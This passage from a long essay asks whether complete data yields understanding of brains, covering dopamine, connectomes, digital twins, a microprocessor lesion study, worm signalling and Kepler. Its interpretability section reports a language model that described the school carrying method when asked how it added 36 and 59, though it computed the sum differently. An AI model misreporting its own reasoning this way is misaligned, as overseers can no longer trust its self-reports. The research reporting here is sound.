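Here r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward the learner expects from a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward prediction error, δ, is what the learner uses to correct its expectations. When juice arrives unexpectedly, both expectations are near zero, so δ is positive. When a cue predicts juice, V suddenly rises, so δ is positive again. When the expected juice arrives, r cancels V(now) and δ is about zero. If the juice fails to arrive, δ is negative.

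The resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors does not by itself show that dopamine drives learning. *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (Steinberg and colleagues, 2013) tested for a causal role using an effect called blocking. A rat that already knows one cue predicts sugar normally learns little about a second cue added alongside it, because it already expects the sugar. When the experimenters used light to activate dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue.

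The challenges concern what the dopamine signal represents. Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals look back from a reward to work out what caused it, and that dopamine marks the events worth explaining in this way. In one of several experiments designed to separate the two theories, they gave inexperienced mice sugar at random times. The dopamine response grew with repetition, although the rewards were no more surprising than before. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) reported experiments on mice that fitted a different model, in which dopamine sets how fast an animal adjusts its behaviour rather than signalling how wrong its prediction was.

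Qian and colleagues (2025) defended the older theory, temporal-difference learning, in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice extra rewards between trials. When these came without warning, the mice's response to the original cue weakened, and so did the dopamine signal. When the extra rewards had their own cue, neither weakened. Jeong and colleagues' model did not predict this difference, but temporal-difference learning did, provided the theorists gave the simulated animal a suitable way of representing the wait between trials.

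That proviso matters because the expected reward V depends on how the animal divides its experience into situations, which nobody can observe directly. A theorist who chooses the division after seeing the results can make the theory fit many of them. Still, at Marr's computational level, critics and defenders largely agree that dopamine helps animals learn which events and actions lead to reward. They disagree about the algorithm. The prediction-error theory remains a strong candidate for at least part of what dopamine does, but it's less settled than textbook accounts suggest.

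### What the maps cover

The only adult brains with complete wiring maps belong to very small animals. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the whole brain of one female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million chemical synapses. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg et al., 2025) maps the brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, of an adult male, with more than 160,000 neurons in total. Researchers can compare the two maps to look for wiring behind differences in behaviour between the sexes.

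The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex counted above comes from MICrONS, a large American project that published its main results in 2025. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, according to Knowable Magazine's *Mapping the brain to understand the mind* (2022), so the sample's 120,000 are roughly 0.17% of the total. The sample is valuable because researchers recorded how more than 70,000 of its neurons responded while the mouse watched videos. After cutting up the tissue, they could look up the connections of many of those same cells.

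*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe et al., 2024) describes the human sample. Surgeons had removed the tissue from a woman with epilepsy to reach a deeper part of her brain. It holds about 57,000 cells, most of them glia, and roughly 150 million synapses. Jain and Lichtman mention some findings that surprised the people who mapped it, including pairs of neurons with much stronger connections than expected and nerve fibres that form knots. Since the sample is about a millionth of one brain, nobody can say yet how common these are.

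Progress is slow partly because making a map takes many steps. Lichtman told Knowable Magazine that a project with 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of working, will finish only one time in eight.

Finished maps also leave out most of a circuit's molecules, including its receptors and ion channels. Jain and Lichtman add that neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin can switch a circuit into a different state without changing its structure in a way that a microscope would normally detect. Some groups are therefore trying to label molecules in the tissue they map. For now, modellers have to estimate the missing quantities. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (2017) that realistic network models are bound to have too many unknowns, even with the best available data on connections.

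Studies of the fly's wiring suggest two different pictures of how its brain works. Some find that the wiring is a small-world network, which could mean that signals spread efficiently through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) adds simple assumptions about how activity flows along the connections, and finds many small circuits that operate almost independently, so that stimulating one has little effect on the others. It concludes that experimenters will have to stimulate real neurons to find out how far signals travel.

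### Predicting activity from wiring

Researchers can estimate the missing quantities by looking for values that would let the circuit do its job. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried this on the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. They built an artificial network of 45,669 neurons of 64 cell types, and connected two model neurons only where the map shows synapses between the real ones. They assumed that all cells of a type behave alike and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million for a network without the map.

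They then trained the network to work out the direction and speed of motion in video clips, adjusting the 734 numbers without using any recordings from flies. They repeated the training to get 50 versions of the network, and compared the ten best with what 26 earlier studies had measured in real flies.

Many cells in the fly's visual system respond mainly to either brightening or darkening. The ten models' median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges, that T5 cells detect the motion of dark edges, and that the cells feeding into them don't detect motion. However, the best group of models predicted the reverse of the true response for one cell type, Tm4.

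The score of 32 out of 32 is less impressive than it looks, because networks with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers also did well on brightening and darkening. Most of that success seems to come from knowing which connections excite and which inhibit. To predict which cells detect motion and in which direction, Lappalainen and colleagues needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task. Networks with random values predicted this poorly, and so did trained networks that had only a coarse map of which cell types connect.

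Even together, these did not always lead to one answer. For T4c, a cell that responds to upward motion in real flies, the 50 models fell into three groups. In one group the cell responded to upward motion, in another to downward motion, and in the third to no particular direction. The first group did best on the training task, but its average error was less than half a per cent below the second group's (5.297 against 5.316), so task performance barely distinguished the correct direction from the opposite one. With a single measurement from a real T4c cell, researchers could identify the right group and also correctly predict the behaviour of two other cell types.

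This explanation is at the physical level, but it starts from a guess made at the computational level. The guess was good because biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades. The 26 studies predate the model, so its agreement with them is a real test of the method but not a forecast of unknown results. The model also makes some forecasts, including that a cell type called TmY3 may detect motion by a separate route. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) worked from the wiring without training a network. He predicted that six other cell types help the fly see shapes by signalling the orientation of lines. Experimenters can check both predictions.

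It is unclear whether the method would work for a circuit whose task is unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues simulated artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, and found that knowing which units were connected, but not how strongly, was enough to predict activity well when connections were sparse. The typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when each network had 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80%. This is encouraging because real brains have sparse connections, but the modellers in the simulation also knew exactly what task the original network performed.

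### A digital twin of mouse visual cortex

A digital twin is a model trained on recordings of particular neurons to predict their activity, without using their wiring. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), the largest such project for the mouse, used recordings of about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. Each mouse watched videos with its head fixed and could run on a treadmill. The neurons contained a protein that glows when they are active, and a microscope recorded the glow about six or seven times a second. That is fast enough to follow changes in activity but far too slow to time individual spikes.

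The model has a large shared part, the core, which turns video into a set of visual features. Smaller parts account for where the mouse is looking, its running and the width of its pupils, and combine the features to predict each neuron's response. Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and then froze it. For four new mice, they fitted only the smaller parts, using 4 to 76 minutes of recordings from each. They compared these models with others trained from scratch, each on one mouse.

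Each model's score was the correlation between its predictions and the recorded responses, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation possible given how much a neuron's responses vary between showings of the same video. A perfect model would score 1. With the shared core, the typical neuron in every new mouse scored above 0.65 on unseen videos after less than 30 minutes of recordings, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 is good for this field, but squaring it suggests that the model captures only about two-fifths of the predictable variation in a typical neuron's responses.

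The more demanding test used images unlike those in the training videos, such as drifting striped patches, flashing dots and patterned noise. Earlier models had performed poorly after this kind of change. With 16 minutes of data from a new mouse watching ordinary video, the model scored above 0.55 on the striped patches. It could also substitute for some classic experiments. For the 11% of neurons most sensitive to the tilt of a pattern, the model predicted which tilt would excite each neuron most, with a median error of 4 degrees relative to the measured tilt.

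Wang and colleagues then built a twin of the MICrONS mouse. A simple classifier, using only the numbers the model had learned for each neuron, could assign neurons to one of 11 anatomical cell types with 32% accuracy, where guessing would give 9%. The model had never received anatomical data, so cells of different shapes must differ somewhat in what they respond to.

Researchers now use such twins for experiments that would be impossible on an animal. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* screened more than a million images for each neuron to find those that would excite or suppress it most. The first limitation the paper lists is that its conclusions rest on the model's responses, not on direct experiments. The usual remedy is to show the best images to the real animal and check whether its neurons respond as predicted. *Functional bipartite invariance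 in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) includes this check. Even a good twin can differ from older methods. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), the model placed the part of the screen each neuron responds to closer to the centre than standard measurements did. The cause could be a bias in the model or a flaw in the standard method.

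A digital twin alone doesn't explain a circuit at any of Marr's levels. The parts of its core don't correspond to particular cells, and it is trained to imitate the circuit accurately rather than to perform the brain's own task.

### New stimuli, new animals and new tasks

Neuroscience models' predictions carry over best to new stimuli. In 1952, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the squid nerve, with constants measured at fixed voltages, predicted how the nerve spikes when its voltage is free to change. The mouse model also predicts responses to new stimuli, but less accurately.

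Applying a model to a new animal usually requires new measurements. Hodgkin and Huxley expected that nerves in other tissues would need different constants, even if equations of the same form applied. The mouse model needs recordings from each new mouse because its frozen core contains no information about what each of that animal's neurons responds to. The study included only mice. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026) extends the approach to signals from the eye that go to a different part of the mouse brain, but that required a new model with new recordings.

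There is very little evidence about how well either model would predict neural activity during new tasks. The fly network learned to detect motion, but the real circuit contributes to many other tasks, and the network leaves out neuromodulators, which might matter more for those. Both models were also scored against intact circuits, so their scores are weak evidence of what would happen if someone silenced some of the cells. Wang and colleagues describe their model as covering parts of the visual system under passive viewing. The mice didn't have to make decisions about what they saw and gained nothing from it, so nobody knows how well the model would predict the activity of the same neurons in a mouse using its eyes to find food or avoid a predator.

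## Whether complete data about a system yields understanding of it

Neuroscientists have good reason to blame the limits of their models on missing data, but they might not know how to use that data if they had it. In that case, the field would need new concepts and methods, and more recordings would help only a little. Nobody has complete data about a whole mammalian brain, so studying one can't settle the question. Researchers do have complete or nearly complete data about some other systems, including an old computer chip and today's artificial neural networks, and they have had the wiring diagram of one small worm for decades.

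### Turing's program

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a small program he had written for a computer at Manchester, using 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-digit number, the machine replied with another number within two seconds. Turing defied anyone who could see only these replies, and not the program, to learn enough to predict the answer to an untried number, even in a thousand years.

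A rough calculation shows why he was confident. If each of the 1,000 units of storage held one binary digit, the storage could hold 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different programs, or about 10³⁰¹. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Many of the programs would do nothing useful or duplicate one another, but an investigator would still have far too many to test.

Turing replied to people who argued that humans cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. For example, a driver may have rules for red and green lights but none for a faulty signal that shows both. Turing agreed that such rules cannot cover every case, but he pointed out that people might still obey laws of behaviour, meaning laws of nature that apply to their bodies. Failing to find these laws would not prove that there are none, since an investigator could also fail to find the rules of a short program.

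Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, read more into the example, treating it as an argument that a complete mathematical description of the mind would take well over a thousand years. They accept that measurements inside the brain reduce the number of equations to consider, just as measuring the charge on the Manchester computer's components would have done. They also accept that supercomputers can test thousands of predictions a second. But they think so many candidate equations remain that neither advance will help much in the foreseeable future. They recommend working on narrower medical and technical problems, and looking for basic principles of the cortex that would rule out many candidates at once.

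Their advice is sensible, but they underrate how much opening a system helps. Someone who could read the Manchester computer's storage could copy out 1,000 units and run the result instead of searching through 10³⁰¹ programs. Even when investigators cannot read the rules directly, they can often study the parts separately. Suppose a system has ten parts, and each could follow any of 100 rules. Someone who sees only the whole system's output may have to consider 10²⁰ combinations, while someone who can isolate each part needs at most 1,000 tests. Hodgkin and Huxley saved work this way when they fixed the voltage of the squid nerve and separated its sodium current from its potassium current.

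Looking inside a system helps less when its parts are hard to isolate, as they are in a brain circuit full of feedback. It also doesn't guarantee an explanation. A person could copy Turing's program, predict every reply correctly and still not know what the calculation was for.

### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that can be inspected completely. The system was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. They had used this map to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

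Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. A chip is useful for this because engineers already know how it works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small internal stores. The circuit that adds whole numbers is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Methods that work well should lead an investigator towards this description.

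"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" starts with the chip's wiring. An algorithm like those neuroscientists use to find cell types sorted the transistors around three registers by their connections. It found several groups, including one whose transistors store information in time with the chip's clock and others whose transistors mostly turn a signal into its opposite. These groups reflect real features of the circuit, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping did not explain how the processor computes.

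Jonas and Kording then imitated brain lesions. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| Two games started and one failed | 186 |
| One game started and two failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

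The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one count must be slightly wrong. According to The Intrinsic Perspective, 98 of the 186 transistors that mattered to a single game mattered only to Donkey Kong.

The chip has no Donkey Kong circuit, though a researcher who found the same pattern in an animal might announce one. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, that any program can use. A transistor can still be essential to just one of three games, because the games use different instructions and different numbers. For instance, if only one game added numbers large enough to need a certain carry, damage to the part that performs the carry would stop only that game. From the lesion, a researcher can correctly identify what the game needs, but not what the transistor does, and Jonas and Kording doubted that the results would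 apply to a fourth game.

The methods that relied on recordings did little better. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, much as cells in visual cortex are tuned to stripes. Yet none of the five transistors they showed was directly related to brightness, and the apparent tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, as brain scanners do, they found rhythms that resembled those in brain recordings, but on the chip these rhythms are by-products of the computation.

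They also applied Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal's past helps to predict a second signal beyond what the second signal's own past predicts. The test correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, a register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. They then reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns. Some closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals matter to the chip, but knowing that they exist explains little about how it processes information.

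Jonas and Kording had complete data about the chip, and the data was enough if understanding means being able to predict what the chip will do next, because the simulator runs the games. They acknowledge that the wiring map made the simulation possible. The map was sufficient because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, which neuroscientists don't know for most neurons.

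### Objections to the chip study

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's objection that brains and processors are too different for the comparison to work. He argued that many programs can run on the same processor, but in a brain the software and the hardware are the same thing, and learning changes the circuits. Evolution also shaped brains over millions of years to do particular things very well, while a small team designed the 6502 processor to an exact specification. He therefore saw no reason to expect methods for understanding one to work on the other.

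*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay on a personal blog, develops the point about design by observing that engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate so that people who write games don't have to think about transistors. Studying transistors therefore reveals little about games. Brains evolved without this reason to keep their levels separate. The essay adds that neuroscientists can already erase particular memories in animals and read an animal's future path from its brain activity, which would be hard to explain if their methods revealed nothing about function.

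These differences limit what the chip study can prove. Tuning curves were misleading about the chip, but in the visual cortex they gave modellers a good starting point for explaining how cells respond to stripes. Jonas and Kording themselves advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains. Still, they found tuning, rhythms and brain-like correlations in a system where those patterns had little to do with function. So when neuroscientists find the same patterns in a brain, they need further evidence before they can say what the patterns are for.

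The choice of behaviours was also poor. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and the controls had not yet been reconstructed. The chip only started each game and ran it for ten simulated seconds. Checking whether a game draws its first picture is a crude test, like assessing a brain injury by whether the patient wakes up. Jonas and Kording could have learned more from each lesion if they had made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. They agree, but point out that finding a behaviour that uses only one of a brain's computations is extremely difficult. Experimenters do sometimes come close. When they recorded the fly's compass in darkness, they removed the effect of landmarks and could watch the circuit track only the fly's turns.

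Jonas and Kording also think a better theory would have helped. Even if they had not known that processors contain adders, someone with a good theory could have told them to look for one. The history of the fly's compass supports this, because theorists had proposed ring attractors decades before anyone found the ring of cells in the fly. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches they were using at the time. They call their own use of those approaches naive, so the study is stronger evidence that applying standard analyses to large datasets is not enough to explain a system than that a skilled experimenter would fail.

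### A worm with 302 neurons

In 1986, Sydney Brenner and his colleagues published a nearly complete diagram of how the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* connect. Brenner later harshly criticised plans to do the same for larger brains, and Katz reports that he called connectomics a "form of insanity". Chomsky's complaint that nobody can predict the worm's behaviour from its wiring is still largely fair. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in 2026, describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

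However, the data on the worm are incomplete. Like the larger connectomes, its wiring diagram is a poor guide to how strong a connection is. It also often doesn't show whether the connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell, or how quickly it acts. Knowing which chemicals a neuron uses does not always settle whether it excites or inhibits another. For instance, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY by releasing others.

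In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly measured how neurons in the worm influence one another. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds with a laser, and recorded which others responded. With 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

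They then compared the responses with predictions based on the wiring. Because signals can travel along many routes through a network, they used a simulation instead of looking up each pair in the diagram. The simulation took connection strengths from the diagram, estimated excitation and inhibition from gene activity, and used common assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger real ones. Over all pairs, though, the agreement was so poor that R², a measure of fit, was negative, which means that predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Some neurons responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response, and many others did not respond to a neuron that connects directly to them.

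The estimated connection strengths might have been wrong, so Randi and colleagues chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections missing from the diagram. The fit improved but remained poor.

### Signals outside the wiring

Part of the explanation is extrasynaptic signalling, in which a neuron releases chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells, whether or not it touches them. Randi and colleagues tested how much this matters with 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release many of these chemicals. The mutants' responses matched the wiring somewhat better than those of ordinary worms, as expected if some signals in ordinary worms bypass the wiring.

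The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has only a few, weak outgoing connections. When the experimenters activated it in ordinary worms, three types of neuron responded strongly, although the wiring predicted that none would. In the mutants these responses were weak or absent. All three types have receptors for chemicals that RID produces. The rest of the data contained 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, and their signals were about as fast as others in the worm.

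Researchers can map possible routes for such signals by matching the cells that release a chemical to the cells that have a receptor for it. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* did this for serotonin, dopamine and two related chemicals. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* did it for neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules, and found a dense network whose most connected neurons include several that few people had studied. These maps show only where a signal could go. Whether it goes there at a given moment depends on the activity of the releasing neuron and the state of the receiving one.

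The state of the worm matters too. In Randi and colleagues' recordings, a neuron's response to the same stimulus could vary in size and even switch between excitation and inhibition. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that worms can learn within a minute, so a map averaged over many trials cannot explain moment-to-moment changes in behaviour. It also notes that each worm's neural activity is unique. Even a perfect map of one worm might therefore not predict what another will do.

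The atlas also has weaknesses. The engineered worms moved at an average of 0.02 millimetres per second in the experimental condition, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their signals may differ too. The simulation could have failed because its assumptions about timing or strength were wrong, rather than because the wiring omits so much. But Randi and colleagues point out that they can see the mismatch without the simulation, in cases such as RID.

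Chomsky suggested that researchers could not predict what the worm would do because they were looking in the wrong place. The atlas partly supports him, since some of the signals do not travel through the wiring. But it also shows that more data can help. Randi and colleagues used their measurements to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms, and did so better than they could from the wiring. In the worm, then, some of the difficulty that seemed to come from a lack of concepts came from not having the right measurements.

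### Attempts to model the worm

Some modellers now use recordings of neural activity to fill in what the wiring diagram omits. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) focuses on about 15 neurons closely involved in crawling forwards and backwards, and treats more than 100 others as their inputs. After the modellers fitted the model to recordings from across the brain, it reproduced the worm's apparently random switches between the two directions. Because the model's parts correspond to real neurons and connections, they could also use it to study what each kind of connection contributes.

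*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movement from its neural activity, including activity kept out of the training data. No single experiment records every neuron, so the modellers assumed that, given the worm's behaviour, each neuron's activity was independent of the others'. This assumption let them build a model from partial recordings, but it also removed most of the interactions that an explanation of the circuit would have to describe.

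People who want to simulate the whole animal have to decide how to judge their success. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to build a digital *C. elegans*, has considered using a version of Turing's imitation game. *OpenWorm*, a 2014 paper about the project, describes the computer scientist David Harel's version, which judges a model by how well it mimics the animal's behaviour. The test has some appeal because there is no formula for what a worm should do, but a model could pass for reasons unrelated to how the worm works.

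In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a network based on the worm's wiring to a simulated fruit fly body. The network received signals from the fly's senses, and an artificial neural network learned to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. It learned through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and their wiring did not evolve to control walking. Brunton and colleagues call the model biologically meaningless. When researchers connect a brain map to a body through a trained network, the trained network may be producing behavior that they attribute to the map.

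One way to test what a connectome's wiring contributes is to scramble it. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small extra component that read their output. On a set of test tasks, randomised networks of the same size often did better than the real wiring. This is weak evidence about worms, because worms do not face these tasks and the results depended heavily on how the networks were set up. But it suggests that an engineer who copies an animal's wiring, and little else, should not expect a more capable machine.

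The best explanations of the worm's behaviour have come from narrower questions. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, Talya Kramer and her colleagues at MIT traced how worms turn towards smells they like and away from ones they dislike. According to an MIT announcement reposted by SoylentNews, they identified a sequence of activity in ten neurons that takes the worm from crawling forwards to reversing, turning and crawling forwards again. The activity of one neuron, SAA, predicted which way the worm would turn. Another, RIM, released the neuromodulator tyramine, which let other neurons in the sequence change their activity to carry out the turn. Removing RIM's tyramine largely disrupted both the sequence and the navigation.

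The worm experiment by Kramer and her colleagues is much more informative than Jonas and Kording's lesions on the chip. The lesions showed only whether a game had failed, while Kramer and her colleagues recorded what the circuit did at each stage and then removed a signal whose role they had already identified. They also chose a behaviour with a clear goal. Their work suggests that neuroscientists can explain parts of the worm's behaviour by combining the wiring with recordings and interventions, even though nobody can yet predict the whole animal's behaviour.

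### Artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks avoid one of the main objections to the chip study, because nobody designs their inner workings. Engineers choose a network's layout and then train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its weights (the numerical strengths of its connections) to reduce its errors. What the network learns is stored in the same weights it computes with, so Sejnowski's distinction between software and hardware hardly applies. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight, repeat any input exactly and change any part.

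Even with this access, people struggle to explain how such networks work. Jonas and Kording observed that researchers had made some progress with image-classifying networks but that more complex ones remained opaque. They wrote that the brain may be hard to understand for the same reason if it learns by anything like gradient descent. In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel argues that if even small artificial networks are black boxes to the people who build them, neuroscientists should expect the brain to be even more opaque, and that their task may be close to impossible. He also thinks a mature neuroscience would have given AI researchers methods for explaining their networks. As evidence that neuroscience has not done so, he notes that only one of the 75 references in a leading paper on the subject resembled a traditional neuroscience paper.

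Trained networks can be partly understood, though. Interpretability, the study of how they produce their outputs, has made real progress since Jonas and Kording wrote. In one of the most detailed studies, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single units in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, much as single transistors take part in many operations. So the team trained a second network to imitate parts of the first, using units called features that are active less often and easier to interpret. They could then trace which features influenced which others as the model answered a question.

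Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found features inside the model related to Texas that led to the answer, Austin. To test whether these features led to the answer, they replaced them with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento. The test has the same logic as a stimulation experiment on an animal, but the researchers could choose exactly what to change and knew in advance what should follow if their account was right.

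They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even this partial success counts against Hoel's claim that such understanding is nearly impossible, but it doesn't suggest that complete data is enough. Researchers could read the weights from the start, and the progress came from a new way of dividing the network into parts that people can interpret. Brains may be easier to understand in one respect, because the same types of neurons recur from animal to animal, which helped researchers explain the fly's compass. But neuroscientists cannot read a brain's connection strengths from a file or run the same brain twice from an identical state.

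Lindsey and colleagues' work on arithmetic in a language model shows that an investigator who sees only the model's outputs can miss how it produces them. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

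## The comparison with Brahe and Kepler

Some writers think neuroscience is at the stage astronomy had reached around 1600. Tycho Brahe had spent decades measuring the planets' positions in the sky, but nobody had found the rules behind his measurements. Johannes Kepler then used those measurements to find three short laws of planetary motion. On this view, neuroscientists already have many of the observations they need, but not the laws that explain them.

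Optimists may conclude from the comparison with Brahe and Kepler that laws of the brain will be found soon, and sceptics that nobody should extrapolate from brains until they are. Both conclusions require neuroscience to resemble astronomy in the ways that let Kepler succeed.

### Who has made the comparison

Shimon Edelman, a psychologist at Cornell, used the comparison in the title of a book review, *Brahe, looking for Kepler* (2000). In the abstract, he writes that the range and accessibility of the book's data on the brain more than make up for its peculiar theoretical stance.

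In *Is Science Nearing Its Limits?* (2008), his summary of a 2007 conference, the astrophysicist Jean-Pierre Luminet wrote that he would have compared the theories of brain scientists to astronomy and physics in the time of Galileo and Kepler. After hearing lectures by Gerald Edelman and Wolf Singer, he thought Newton's time might be a better match. Kepler published his first two laws in 1609 and Newton his theory of gravitation in 1687, so the two comparisons are almost 80 years apart.

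Other writers compare neuroscience to different periods of science. Northoff (2019), in *Lessons From Astronomy and Biology for the Mind*, calls the current view of the brain pre-Copernican. Gamez (2012), in *From baconian to popperian neuroscience*, compares the past 50 years of neuroscience to the seventeenth century, which began with Francis Bacon's call to gather data systematically. He thinks neuroscientists should now collect less data and test bolder theories. An online essay by aarysh, *The man that mapped the sky*, likens Brahe's records to the Allen Institute's maps of mouse and human brains. Borthwick, in *Unlocking the Brain With Open Data*, uses a modern example, the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, whose leaders changed astronomy by making their data freely available. Scientists also apply the story of Brahe and Kepler to other subjects, including cell biology in *Empirical methods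 that provide physical descriptions of dynamic cellular processes* and AI-generated mathematics in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026).

### Accurate predictions from a wrong model

Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, put the Earth at rest and built the planets' motions out of circles. In his model, each planet travels around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle, the deferent. Together the two circles reproduce the way planets sometimes stop against the background of stars, go backwards for a while and then go forwards again.

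This picture is wrong, but it works because the motion of Mars, as seen from the Earth, combines two nearly circular motions, the orbits of Mars and the Earth around the Sun. Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, points out that if the planets moved in perfect circles at constant speeds, Ptolemy's model would give their directions exactly.

Real orbits are slightly oval, and a planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. Ptolemy allowed for this by moving the Earth a little away from the centre of the deferent. He added a point called the equant at the same distance on the other side of the centre, and made the epicycle travel around the deferent at a steady rate as seen from there. According to *From heliocentrism to epicycles* (2022), models with an epicycle and an off-centre circle but no equant could misplace Mars by around 10 degrees.

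Ptolemy could measure the directions of the planets but not their distances, so a model could fit his measurements and still get the distances wrong. To get the Moon's direction right, he had to let its distance vary by almost a factor of two. The Moon would then sometimes look nearly twice as wide as at other times, which it doesn't.

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun at the centre. Rushkin says Copernicus had no new observations or mathematical techniques, but thought Ptolemy's model contained too many coincidences. For example, in Ptolemy's model Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all took exactly one year to go around their epicycles. Copernicus could explain this because all three epicycles were really the Earth's own orbit. He kept the circles, though, and still needed small epicycles to correct them. Boccaletti (2001), in *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse*, quotes an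 early sketch in which Copernicus counted 34 circles altogether.

Brahe preferred a third arrangement, in which the Sun goes around the Earth and the other planets go around the Sun. It predicts the same planetary positions as Copernicus's arrangement, so Brahe could not have settled which was right just by measuring those positions more accurately.

### Eight arcminutes

The star positions in Ptolemy's catalogue are off by about a degree, or about twice the width of the full Moon, according to *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017). *The epic journey from Kepler's laws to Newton's law of universal gravitation* (2008) traces Brahe's ambition to 1563, when Jupiter and Saturn appeared close together and he realised how poor the existing data were. He later observed for more than twenty years from an island the king of Denmark had given him, and measured positions to within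 about two arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree).

When Brahe died in 1601, Kepler took over his records and kept working on Mars. He began with a circle and an equant, as Ptolemy had, but he put the Sun where Ptolemy had put the Earth and allowed the Sun and the equant to be at different distances from the centre. In his best fit, the ratio of those distances was close to 5 to 3, and the model gave the direction of Mars from the Sun to within about two arcminutes. Rushkin works backwards from the true orbit and finds that 5 to 3 is the best ratio for a model of this kind.

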